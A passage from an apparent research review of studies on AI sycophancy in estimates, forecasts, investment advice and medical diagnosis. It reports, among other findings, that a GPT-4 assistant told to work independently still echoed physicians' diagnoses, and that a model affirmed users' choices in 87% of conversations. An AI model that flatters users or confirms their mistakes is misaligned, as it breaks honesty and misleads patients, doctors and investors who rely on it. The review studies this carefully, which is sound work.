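- **Sycophancy backfires.** If flattery drove people away from their leanings, more of it should have reduced polarization further. It did the opposite.
- **The chat only added noise.** Confused people give more random answers, which can bring two groups' averages closer together. But random answers would not have made people more accurate.
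- **The chat only gave people time to think.** The sycophantic chats also lasted about three minutes, and they had no clear effect on polarization.

The first two explanations fit the data badly. Noise may account for part of the overall fall in polarization, because three of the tasks were yes-or-no choices. A person who was going to say yes can only stick with yes or switch to no, so any added randomness narrows the gap between the two sides. When the researchers replaced these three choices with ratings of how sure people were, the fall shrank from 0.22 to 0.14, which is still unlikely to be due to chance.

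Extra time to think is harder to rule out as an explanation, because people in the no-AI control went straight from their leaning to their decision, without three minutes to reconsider. The results from the sycophantic chats show that content matters, but not that time had no effect. Extra thought might have weakened people's leanings while the chatbot's encouragement strengthened them again. This is a bigger problem for the accuracy result, where the two chatbots did not clearly differ. Part of the reduction in errors may have come from spending longer on the problem, and a control group with three minutes to think alone would have shown how much.

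### People who lean the wrong way

The experiment comes closer than most to testing whether ordinary AI advice helps people who start from a mistake, but it does not test this directly. On 23 of the 30 tasks, neither of the two leanings on offer is wrong. The other seven tasks are objective, and their correct answers can be worked out from the wording, but the leanings were often too vague to be right or wrong.

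| Objective task | Correct answer | Leanings offered | Wrong leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance that a marble came from the red bag** | 43% | Probably red, or probably blue | Probably red |
| **Share of a budget to spend on milk** | 67% | More on milk, or more on juice | More on juice |
| **Value of a company seen earlier, from $0 to $200** | $50 | Higher end, or lower end | Higher end |
| **Total tax on an income of $50,000** | $10,500 | Smaller share, or larger share | Unclear |
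| **Next year's earnings, after $75,000 this year** | $84,000 | Higher forecast, or lower forecast | Unclear |
| **Weight of a bucket, from reports of 30 and 70 pounds** | 60 pounds | Very close to 70, or closer to the middle | Unclear |
| **Lowest-value fish worth keeping** | About $5.55 | Stop earlier, or hold out for longer | Unclear |

Only the first three tasks clearly separate people who started out right from people who started out wrong. In the bucket task, for example, the separation is unclear because 60 pounds is exactly halfway between Bob's report of 70 and the middle of the range, 50.

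Polarization can fall even as some people's answers become less accurate. Suppose people who think the company's value is on the higher end guess $120 on average, and people who think it is on the lower end guess $60. If a chat moves the averages to $110 and $70, polarization falls, but only the first group gets closer to the true value of $50, while the second moves further from it. For the marble, the correct answer of 43% could easily lie between the two groups' averages, in which case moving closer together would help both.

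Average accuracy can also improve while people who began with a mistake become less accurate. In a hypothetical group, 60% of participants lean the right way, and their errors shrink by 0.30 standard deviations after they talk to the chatbot. The other 40% lean the wrong way, and their errors grow by 0.15. The average error still falls by 0.12, as it did in the experiment.

The polarization result makes such an extreme pattern unlikely. If the ordinary chat had moved people who leaned the right way closer to the truth and people who leaned the wrong way further from it, the two groups would generally have moved apart. On the objective tasks, it brought them 0.18 standard deviations closer together. People who leaned the wrong way therefore probably did not end up further from the truth on average, though the chatbot may have talked some of them out of a mistake and confirmed others in theirs.

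Conlon and Schwardmann do not report results separately for people whose leaning was wrong. The closest comparison, in their appendix, is between people who had misunderstood the task and everyone else. In about 9% of cases, the participant got at least one comprehension question wrong on the first try and had to correct the answer before continuing. The ordinary chat reduced polarization by 0.38 in these cases and by 0.20 in the rest. This is consistent with the chatbot helping most where people understood least, but the difference could be due to chance. Whether someone understood the instructions also doesn't establish whether they leaned the right way.

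A reanalysis of the marble, budget and company tasks could provide a more direct test. Each task has about 500 decisions, split between three conditions. If half of the participants leaned the wrong way, the three tasks together would have about 250 decisions per condition that began with a wrong leaning. That is enough to detect serious harm from the chatbot's agreement, but not to reliably measure an effect as small as 0.12. The company task would be especially informative because participants had to remember a grid of icons that the chatbot never saw, so its agreement was no evidence that they remembered correctly.

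### How the chats differed from ordinary use

The chatbots had no information about a task beyond what was in participants' messages, and the ready-made opening messages often left out important numbers. The message about the shared fund, for example, mentioned that the money "gets multiplied" but not by how much. Participants edited the opening message in only 14% of chats, though some supplied the numbers later, as the person who contributed $1.61 did. A user who pasted in the whole tax schedule would probably get the exact answer from a current model, so ordinary advice could improve accuracy by more than it did here.

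In other respects, the experiment may understate the danger. Participants had formed their leanings moments earlier, about unfamiliar problems, and had little reason to defend them. A doctor who has examined a patient or an investor who has followed a company for years starts with a more settled judgment. The chats were also short. The chatbot wrote about 170 words in each, which left little room for the gradual reinforcement that Chandra and colleagues simulated over 100 rounds. Participants also had few useful checks to skip, so extra confidence could do little damage.

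The result fits the earlier model of an adviser that copies the user only some of the time. It is also compatible with the poor results of Bo and colleagues' agreeing chatbot. That chatbot could never hint at a better method, whereas nearly a quarter of the points raised by the more sycophantic chatbot in this experiment went against the user's leaning.

Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identity or self-image is at stake, such as in politics and conflicts between people. Models seem especially likely to take the user's side in personal matters. Stanford University (2026) reports that in Cheng and colleagues' research on personal conflicts, models endorsed the user's position 49% more often than humans did in response to general requests for advice and Reddit posts. Someone who asks whether they were right to stop speaking to a friend may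 hear less of the other side than someone who asks how to divide $1,000 between savings and shares.

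## Estimates, forecasts and investment choices

Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks included an earnings forecast, a tax bill and a choice between savings and shares. Questions like these often have numerical answers, so a sycophantic adviser can move its answer towards the user's without matching it exactly.

### Why a second estimate helps

Suppose the true value is 100, the user estimates 130 and an independent adviser estimates 90. Averaging the two gives 110, which reduces the user's error from 30 to 10 because one estimate was too high and the other too low. If the adviser echoes 130, the average stays at 130. If the adviser moves halfway to the user's estimate and says 110, the average is 120.

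This works even if the adviser knows no more than the user. The table shows how much the user's typical error shrinks when the two are equally accurate, their errors are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low.

| | User averages the two estimates | User moves 27% of the way to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent adviser** | 29% | 22% |
| **Adviser that moves halfway to the user's estimate** | 21% | 12% |
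| **Adviser that echoes the user** | 0% | 0% |

The second column is closer to what people do. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students to date 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students then saw another student's estimate for each event and could revise their own, with a bonus for accuracy. On average, they moved only 27% of the way to the advice, although the advisers were about as accurate as they were. Even so, their average error fell by 20%, from 56 years to 45.

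Yaniv attributes this caution to people knowing the reasons for their own estimate but not the reasons for the adviser's. The students got most of the benefit just by considering a second opinion. Yaniv calculated that giving the advice 17 percentage points more weight each time would have reduced their errors by only another 3% to 6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Responses also vary widely around the 27% average. Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people tend either to choose one of the two estimates or to average them, and that averaging was more effective.

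### Advice built from the user's own estimate

In another of Yaniv's experiments, a computer generated advice by adding 15 to 75 years to each participant's first estimate, or subtracting them, and presented the result as another person's opinion. Half of the advice pointed towards the truth and half away from it. None of the 76 participants noticed how the computer had produced the advice, and they moved their estimates roughly 30% of the way towards it, much as they did with real advice. Their average error barely changed, from 65.6 years to 63.4.

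This advice always disagreed with the participant, so it was not sycophantic. But the result shows that people can give advice as much weight as usual even when it contains almost no information beyond their own first guess.

People also give less weight to advice that is far from their own estimate, but such advice can still move them further. In a study by Yaniv that used real students' estimates as advice, the more knowledgeable participants moved 33% of the way to nearby advice and 17% of the way to distant advice. The nearby advice was about 24 years from their estimate and the distant advice about 94, so they moved roughly 8 years in the first case and 16 in the second. An adviser that shifts its answer towards the user's may therefore be given more weight but correct less of the error. The less knowledgeable participants did not clearly discount distant advice, and Schultze and colleagues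 (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, concluded that the relationship between distance and weight is more complex than earlier researchers had assumed.

Agreement has a stronger effect on confidence than on accuracy. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) asked people to estimate the calories in various foods and then showed them three other people's estimates. On half of the trials, the researchers drew the three estimates at random from a pool of 100, and on the other half they picked them from those closest to the participant's own (procedure quoted in the blog post *Echo Chamber Confidence*).

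Participants were more accurate after seeing the random estimates but more confident after seeing the similar ones, even though the researchers had explained on screen how they selected the estimates. Yaniv and colleagues suggest that people notice whether opinions agree but neglect whether they are independent. A user who asks a chatbot the same leading question three times could make the same mistake with less warning.

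### A trial of forecasting assistants

In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested whether language models could help people forecast. The 991 participants predicted six figures for the end of that year, including a share index, the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea and the number of commercial flights in operation. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots:

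- **A careful assistant.** The researchers told GPT-4 Turbo to follow the methods of "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records.
- **A deliberately flawed assistant.** They told the same model to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened before.
- **A basic chatbot.** This older, weaker model had instructions not to give forecasts.

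Compared with the basic chatbot, the careful assistant reduced errors by 24% and the flawed one by 28%. The flawed assistant's lead came from one question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, which many participants seem to have confused with the price of a bitcoin. Without that question, the careful assistant reduced errors by 41% and the flawed one by 29%.

Surprisingly, the flawed assistant helped even though all six forecasts it gave when the researchers asked it directly were too high. Its share-index forecast was only 13% too high, and on that question participants who used the assistant made errors less than half as large as those who used the basic chatbot. Its forecast of migrant arrivals was nearly six times the true figure, and the assistant hardly helped on that question. People who have little idea of the right number can benefit from a biased estimate if it is roughly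 the right size. Schoenegger and colleagues also suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model made participants think harder.

The trial provides little evidence about people who start from a mistake, because the researchers did not record participants' forecasts before they consulted the assistant. Without those forecasts, no one can tell whether the people who would have been furthest from the truth gained the most or had their errors confirmed. The researchers divided participants by skill using three short warm-up questions, and the assistants helped both halves about equally, but a skilled forecaster can start far from the truth on a particular question.

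The flawed assistant was also not sycophantic, because its errors came from its instructions rather than the user's opinion. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it could not rule out that people would have forecast better with no AI, although Schoenegger and colleagues think this is unlikely.

*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that the best models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range from January 2026 to November 2027.

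### When many people ask the same model

Organisations often combine forecasts from many people so that individual errors cancel. Advice that improves each person's forecast can stop the errors from cancelling. Without the Bitcoin question, the flawed assistant reduced individual errors but nearly doubled the error of the group's median forecast, from 0.15 to 0.28 on the researchers' standardised scale. With that question included, the group using the flawed assistant had the best median, so Schoenegger and colleagues draw no firm conclusion.

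*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes why this might happen. When many forecasters privately consult the same AI, they can absorb the same error, and averaging their forecasts does not remove it.

An adviser that echoes each person's estimate leaves the group's average unchanged. Suppose the true value is 100 and two people estimate 130 and 70. If the adviser echoes each of them, both remain 30 points off and the group's average stays at 100. If it instead tells both of them 120 and each averages that with their own estimate, they end at 125 and 95. Their average error falls from 30 to 15, but the group's average rises to 110. Sycophancy is therefore more harmful to someone deciding alone than to an organisation that pools many independent forecasts.

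### Chatbots that support or dispute a forecast

*Conversing with a disagreeing LLM improves people's inaccurate predictions* reports two experiments that recorded first forecasts. Across both, 807 adults made 4,564 predictions about how likely various events were. They explained their reasoning to a chatbot that either supported or criticised it, and then predicted again. Participants in the second experiment could earn money for accuracy.

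When people's first prediction was wrong, they ended up more accurate after talking to the critical chatbot than after talking to the supportive one, mainly because they more often moved towards the actual outcome. But talking to a chatbot made people less accurate when their first prediction was accurate.

These results show that a supportive chatbot can leave errors in place that a critical one would reduce. The critical chatbot did not necessarily know more, because any adviser that pulls people away from their first view will help those who were wrong and hurt those who were right.

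Whether such criticism helps overall depends on how good the first forecasts are. Suppose people give an event a 70% chance, and criticism lowers this to 60%. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If such events happen 70% of the time, the criticism raises the average error from 0.21 to 0.22. If they happen only half the time, people were overconfident, and the criticism lowers the average error from 0.29 to 0.26.

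The experiments compare two assigned attitudes, so they do not show whether people did worse with the supportive chatbot than they would have with an independent adviser or no AI.

### Models that share people's biases

A model can confirm a forecaster's or investor's mistake because it has the same bias. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) tested models on a forecasting exercise previously used with people. The models saw a series of numbers and predicted the next two. In such a series, an unusually high or low value partly carries over to the next one, and people tend to overestimate how much. Smaller models made the same error, and they overestimated more when little carried over.

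Someone who expects last month's jump in sales to persist might therefore get the same forecast from one of these models without having shared their own, which would be a coinciding error. The exercise involved no human decisions, so it does not show what people would do with the model's forecast.

Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025), in *Biased echoes*, tested investment advice in a similar way. They asked ChatGPT 3.5, Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000, varying the investor's age (15, 30 or 50) and appetite for risk. With ten attempts at each combination, this came to 270 requests. They then looked up what each recommended fund held and measured five kinds of risk:

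- how much of the money went into American companies
- how far it was concentrated in a few industries
- how much went into the most heavily traded investments of recent months
- how much went into individual shares and other investments that require active management
- how high the funds' fees were

Across four studies, Winder and colleagues found that the models' advice increased all five kinds of risk. Prompts designed to counter the biases only partly helped.

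Winder and colleagues say that the models "reinforce" investors' biases, but they tested only the models' recommendations, and no investor acted on them. The standard request also contained no mistaken belief for a model to endorse. The researchers attribute the biases mainly to the training data, which contains a lot of English-language material about large American companies. An investor who already favours American technology shares may get advice that matches this preference, but someone with no opinion would have received much the same advice. Zhao and colleagues found that profiles of users lowered models' accuracy on questions about company filings. This is closer to sycophancy, but they also tested only the models' answers.

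### A choice with real money

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first stated how much they were inclined to give, then discussed the decision with either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant. Others received no advice.

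When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide £97, it gave the full amount to charity all 20 times. In conversations where it suggested an amount to participants, the average was £36.70, close to the human advisers' average of £35.90. It also affirmed the participant's intended action in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model came to resemble human advisers by accommodating the user's perspective, although other features of a live conversation could also have changed its answer.

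Participants gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a meaningful effect. The data are consistent with participants giving anything from about £10 less to £1 more after talking to the model than with no advice. No amount counts as a mistake, so the experiment shows how far a model may move from its own answer but not whether this made anyone's decision worse.

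### How to isolate sycophantic confirmation

None of these studies isolates the effect of sycophantic confirmation on an estimate, forecast or investment choice. An experiment that did would need a financial decision whose right answer does not depend on how markets perform. For example, two funds might track the same share index, one charging 0.05% a year and the other 1%. If $10,000 grows by 5% a year before fees, the cheaper fund leaves an investor about $4,400 richer after 20 years. Some people will lean towards the expensive one, perhaps because they recognise its name.

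The experiment could run as follows:

1. Participants read about both funds, choose one and say how confident they are.
2. The researchers randomly assign them to one of three groups. One group gets no AI advice but has the same time to reconsider. Another reads advice that a model wrote without seeing their choice. The last reads advice that the same model wrote after seeing it.
3. Everyone can open a fee calculator before making a final choice, and the researchers record who does.
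4. The researchers also ask the model for advice many times without any participant's choice, to separate sycophantic confirmations from coinciding errors.

Comparing the two AI groups among people who first chose the expensive fund would show how much accuracy these people lose when the model receives their choice. Their use of the calculator would show whether the model's agreement stopped them from checking.

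The no-AI group is especially important for numerical estimates. People whose first estimate is far off often come closer on a second attempt without help, so comparing their answers before and after advice would make almost any assistant look useful.

Forecasts are also hard to judge by their results, because chance can make a sensible forecast wrong or a careless one right. Researchers could avoid this problem by using artificial series like those in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. Because they would generate the numbers themselves, they could calculate the best possible forecast and measure how far each person's first and final forecasts are from it.

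## Trials in which doctors or patients bring their own diagnosis to a chatbot

Several medical trials recorded doctors' diagnoses before showing them any AI advice. In some, the model received the diagnosis along with the case, so it could have copied the doctor's mistakes. In others, it received only the case, so it could not have copied any mistake it shared with the doctor.

### An assistant told to think for itself

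In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, chose the most likely and proposed up to three next steps, such as tests. Graders who did not know how a physician had used AI marked each answer out of 19, with four of those points for the final diagnosis and next steps.

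The assistant was a version of GPT-4 with detailed instructions for working alongside a physician. The researchers randomly assigned each session, with up to five physicians, to one of two workflows:

- **AI-first.** These 27 physicians pasted the case into the assistant, read its list of five diagnoses and seven next steps, and then wrote their own answer.
- **AI-second.** These 43 physicians first wrote an answer using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites. They then pasted in the case together with their answer, read the assistant's analysis, and revised or kept what they had written.

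In both workflows, the assistant could also compare the physician's diagnoses with its own and criticise each one.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| **Physicians with ordinary resources** | 75% |
| **Physicians, AI-second** | 82% |
| **Physicians, AI-first** | 85% |
| **Assistant alone** | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two workflows could be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. But AI-first physicians scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

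The trial had no separate group without AI. The 75% is the average for the AI-second physicians' own first answers, so they may have improved partly because they could look at the case again.

AI-second physicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. The physicians had already scored full marks in 61 cases, so scores rose in 61% of the 85 cases with room to improve. The gains were also larger than the losses. Scores rose by three or four points out of four in 13 cases, while 11 of the 12 falls were by a single point.

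### How the physician's diagnoses got into the assistant's list

The researchers wanted two independent opinions, so they instructed the assistant to analyse the case "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input". But in the AI-second workflow, the assistant received the physician's answer in the same message as the case, and the transcripts suggested that it was not ignoring that answer.

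After the trial, Everett and colleagues checked this using two of the six cases:

1. They took 29 AI-second answers and noted the three diagnoses each physician had listed before consulting the assistant.
2. They counted how often the assistant's reply to that physician included all three.
3. They compared the same physicians' diagnoses with 29 lists that the assistant had written for the same cases in AI-first sessions, before it had seen any physician's answer.

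When the assistant had received the physician's three diagnoses, its own list included all three 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not received them. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

The gap for diagnoses is far too large to be explained by chance, even with 29 cases on each side. The comparison is in effect a paired-prompt test that uses real physicians' answers instead of scripted ones, and it shows that telling the assistant to work independently did not make its advice independent. The size of the effect is less certain because the check covered only two cases and GPT-4o decided whether two diagnoses matched. If the assistant borrowed physicians' wording as well as their ideas, matches would have been easier to spot in the AI-second group.

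Some of the overlapping diagnoses may be correct, since a physician's three often include the right one. A list of five also leaves room for at least two others, and the assistant could list a diagnosis and then argue against it. The check counted matches without separating right diagnoses from wrong ones, so it does not show how many mistakes the assistant confirmed or whether it left out correct diagnoses it would otherwise have given. Lopez and colleagues did find such omissions when they gave GPT-4o a clinician's incomplete list, but no physician acted on the results.

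Physicians who answered first and then consulted the AI still improved on their initial answers, so the benefit of the advice outweighed any harm from the AI copying those answers. The accuracy formula predicts this for a good adviser that copies only some of the time.

The assistant's copying of physicians' answers might explain why AI-first physicians made better final decisions, but there are other possible reasons. People may be reluctant to change an answer they have written down. People who read the AI's answer first may also simply adopt it, which helps when the assistant scores 87% but would hurt with a weak one. The trial cannot separate these explanations because the workflows changed both what the physician saw first and what the assistant saw. Separating them would require a third group, in which physicians answered first but the assistant received only the case.

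### Free use of GPT-4

Everett and colleagues took their cases and scoring from the trial of 50 physicians described earlier, in which access to GPT-4 barely raised scores. Goh, Gallo and colleagues ran that trial in late 2023 and let both groups use their ordinary resources (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024).

Physicians with GPT-4 could type whatever they liked, from the whole case to a single question about the diagnosis they favoured. Goh and colleagues compared results by physicians' training and by their experience with the model, but not by whether they had told it their own diagnosis. Sycophancy is therefore another possible reason for the small gain, besides poor prompts and physicians' dismissal of correct advice.

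Everett and colleagues attribute their better result to the assistant's design, because the model alone scored about the same in both trials, as did the physicians without AI. But their participants were also more used to chatbots. About 39% used generative AI at least weekly, whereas 16% of those in the earlier trial used ChatGPT that often.

### Advice that began with the case alone

Google researchers tested AMIE, a medical language model, on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025, *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*). Two physicians read each case and made their own lists of possible diagnoses without help. One then revised their list using internet searches and other references, and the other could also use AMIE. AMIE received the text of the case and a standard opening question, so a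 physician's list could influence its answers only through follow-up questions.

| | With AMIE | With search only |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct diagnosis added to the list** | 73 cases | 37 cases |
| **Correct diagnosis dropped from the list** | 11 cases | 12 cases |

The search group is a better control than a physician's own first answer because it had the same opportunity to revise. Its net gain of 25 cases shows how much people can improve without AI. In a simple before-and-after comparison, all 62 cases gained in the AMIE group would have been credited to AMIE. The AMIE group's slightly worse starting lists do not account for the difference between the groups, because AMIE users added the correct diagnosis to roughly a third of the lists that lacked it, compared with about a fifth in the search group.

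Even so, physicians using AMIE did worse than AMIE alone. In interviews, McDuff and colleagues found that physicians tended to anchor on their first list of diagnoses, and they suggest that asking physicians for that list may have made this worse. Several physicians also noticed that their follow-up questions could lead AMIE towards conclusions the evidence did not support. Others may not have noticed this, and the study did not count how often it happened.

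In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) asked 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, to list up to three diagnoses for complex cases. Doctors in the AI group then saw suggestions that GPT-5 had produced in advance, without using the doctors' own diagnoses, and could revise their lists. The final list contained the correct diagnosis in 57.5% of cases in the AI group and 37.2% in the group without AI.

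The AI group's first lists were right 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for doctors who had no AI. Doctors who knew they could revise their answers may have put less effort into the first one, or the groups may have differed by chance. The gain was 32 points when measured from the AI group's first answers, but 20 when measured against the doctors without AI. An initial judgment is a poor substitute for a no-AI control if people expect help after giving it.

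When a doctor was wrong and GPT-5 was right, the doctor corrected the answer in 85 of 178 cases (48%). Bentegeac and colleagues also report that only one of 69 initially right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. However, the 69 appears to include all the right first answers in the AI group, even those GPT-5 agreed with, so the share of right answers that doctors kept after wrong advice could be lower than 68 of 69.

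Citations can make advice more persuasive whether or not it is right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they were wrong and the model was right, they accepted its answer 77% of the time if it came with a citation and 34% if it did not. But when they were right and the model was wrong, a citation cut the share who kept their answer from 92% to 35%. Doctors might find it similarly hard to doubt a chatbot that repeats their own mistake and cites a source for it.

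### Assistants that follow the consultation

A doctor's suspicions can also reach a model without the doctor stating them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that listens to the consultation and continually updates a list of likely diagnoses. Thirteen Spanish family doctors each spoke to 20 simulated patients. An AI voiced each patient, acting out one of 40 deliberately difficult cases. The researchers randomly chose the consultations in which doctors would see the assistant's suggestions. One of the three authors is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

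After statistical adjustment, doctors included a correct diagnosis among their final three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The assistant also ran in the background when doctors could not see it, so the researchers could measure how often doctors made the same mistake on their own.

| When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong | Doctor's first diagnosis matched it |
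|---|---|
| **Doctor could see the suggestion** | 29 of 51 consultations (57%) |
| **Doctor could not see it** | 19 of 47 consultations (40%) |

The difference may be due to automation bias or to chance. The second row suggests that most of the 29 matches would have happened anyway. Without the hidden suggestions, all of them might have looked like cases of a doctor following the machine.

The doctor's questions may explain some of those shared mistakes. The assistant had only the conversation to work from, and the questions determined much of what was said. A doctor who suspects pneumonia may ask about cough and fever but not about a swollen leg or a recent long flight, which would point to a clot. The conversation then fits pneumonia, and the assistant may suggest it too. Cusacovich and colleagues did not test this explanation. Doing so would require giving the assistant the full case and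 comparing its suggestions with those it made from the conversation.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial with real patients in Kenya. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care, to use a records system with or without GPT-4o. The model read everything the officer entered, including the working diagnosis, except details identifying the patient. It then showed a green signal for no problems, yellow for minor ones or red for serious ones, along with its advice.

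Among 9,347 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose clinician had access to AI and 2.0% of the others. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimated risk of failure was slightly lower with AI, but the difference could be due to chance. Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the records were more likely to judge the diagnosis appropriate when the clinician had access to AI.

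A green signal on a wrong diagnosis would be a false confirmation, and a sycophantic one if the officer's entry had influenced the model. The trial did not measure how often this happened. The experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts for safety and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, but this review could not have caught a wrongly reassuring green signal.

### Whether exposure to the doctor's opinion made a difference

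The table lists the trials that measured diagnostic performance. Their scores cannot be compared across rows because the cases and marking schemes differed.

| Trial | How the doctor's opinion could reach the model | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goh and colleagues** | If the doctor typed it | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| **Everett and colleagues, AI-second** | In the same message as the case | 75% | 82% | 87% |
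| **Everett and colleagues, AI-first** | Only after the AI's first reply | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| **McDuff and colleagues** | Through follow-up questions | 44% | 52% | 59% |
| **Bentegeac and colleagues** | Not at all | 37% | 58% | 77% |
| **Cusacovich and colleagues** | Through the questions the doctor asked | 62% | 75% | No clear difference from doctors |

The largest gain came from advice that could not depend on the doctor's opinion, but this is weak evidence that the independence caused the gain, because none of the trials varied only whether the model received the doctor's opinion. Bentegeac and colleagues also used a newer model, and they note that their doctors without AI had no competing resources, which probably made AI look more useful.

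The gap between doctors with AI and AI alone has at least one cause unrelated to sycophancy, which is that doctors sometimes keep a wrong answer after the AI has shown them the right one. This happened in 93 cases in the kidney trial, which used GPT-5. The resulting loss is well documented, but these trials have not yet measured the loss from models repeating doctors' mistakes.

### Members of the public

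People without medical training have fewer ways to check a chatbot's answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in everyday medical scenarios, decide what care they needed and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search.

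When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group. These users chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

Many people did not tell the chatbot enough, so it mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations. People then often failed to pick out the right suggestion. On average, 34% of the conditions the chatbots suggested were right, compared with 39% of those in people's final answers, so people did only slightly better than if they had chosen among the suggestions at random.

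Some participants in effect brought their own diagnosis by asking leading questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?" Bean and colleagues say these questions constrained the replies. But the researchers did not record what people thought before they used the chatbot, so the study cannot show whether the chatbot confirmed their mistakes.

The study is also a reason for caution about tests with simulated patients, such as the one by Manoranjan and colleagues. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing a patient, these simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results for each scenario did not predict those of real people.

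In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 600 people in Germany how urgently someone with certain symptoms needed care, showed them advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and then asked again. The researchers had obtained the advice in advance, without giving either tool any participant's opinion. Participants' overall accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada and stayed at about 54% with ChatGPT.

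When the symptoms needed only self-care, most people initially thought a doctor was necessary. The table shows how many judged these cases correctly.

| | Before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada** | 13.1% | 36.9% |
| **ChatGPT** | 16.3% | 8.1% |

ChatGPT probably recommended a doctor too often, as people themselves did, so many of these false confirmations would be cases where both made the same mistake. Needless appointments are usually less harmful than missed emergencies, but the example shows that a chatbot's advice can reinforce a common mistake even when the user hasn't told it their opinion. The paper's counts of how many wrong first judgments people corrected cannot be right, because it lists 170 Ada users who started out wrong and received correct advice, but only about 141 of the 301 Ada users started out wrong.

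### Confirmation assigned at random

None of these trials took people with a wrong working diagnosis and randomly assigned whether it was confirmed. The closest experiment, *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), assigned confirmation at random but didn't check whether the diagnosis was wrong.

Eighty-one people without medical expertise read eight short descriptions of symptoms. For each, they chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a scripted AI voice recommend a diagnosis and explain why it fitted the symptoms. The voice recommended the diagnosis they had chosen in a random half of the cases and a different one in the rest.

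| | AI confirmed the diagnosis | AI contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| **Changed their diagnosis** | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| **Average change in confidence** | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| **Average time to decide again** | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

The AI agreed at random, so its agreement could not reflect how easy a case was, though it could have in the studies of pathologists and other clinicians. Confirmation clearly made people more confident, and they spent less than half as long on the second decision. A human-like voice and a flat, mechanical one had much the same effect.

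Confidence rose more when the AI agreed than it fell when the AI disagreed, which Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret as confirmation bias. But the average change of −0.09 points after disagreement combines two groups. People who kept their diagnosis became 0.36 points less confident, while those who switched were 0.24 points more confident in their new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. The loss among those who kept their diagnosis was still much smaller than the gain from agreement, though it may leave out people who were easily shaken, since they may have switched.

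The experiment cannot show how much harm the AI did by confirming diagnoses, because nobody marked the diagnoses right or wrong. There was also no group that reconsidered without hearing the AI, and some of the 98.8% who kept a confirmed diagnosis would have kept it anyway. Participants judged written descriptions instead of their own symptoms, with nothing at stake. The researchers wrote each description from a dataset that links symptoms to a disease, so they could reanalyse the results using that disease as the right answer, though this would be a rough standard because no clinician checked the cases.

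Everett and colleagues could get closer to an answer with data they already have. They could use their full transcripts to find every AI-second case in which the physician's first diagnosis was wrong, then check whether the assistant's list repeated it, whether the list also included the right diagnosis, and what the physician did next. This would show only a correlation, since the physician and the assistant may both make mistakes because a case is hard. The AI-first lists for the same cases would help show which mistakes the assistant tended to make without seeing a physician's answer.

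## Tests of ways to keep AI advice independent of the user's first answer

Everett and colleagues told their assistant to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but its lists overlapped heavily with the physician's. Leaving the first answer out of the prompt is more reliable. Researchers have also tried changing how users word their requests, who answers first, how the assistant replies, and what users do after reading the reply.

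### Leaving the first answer out

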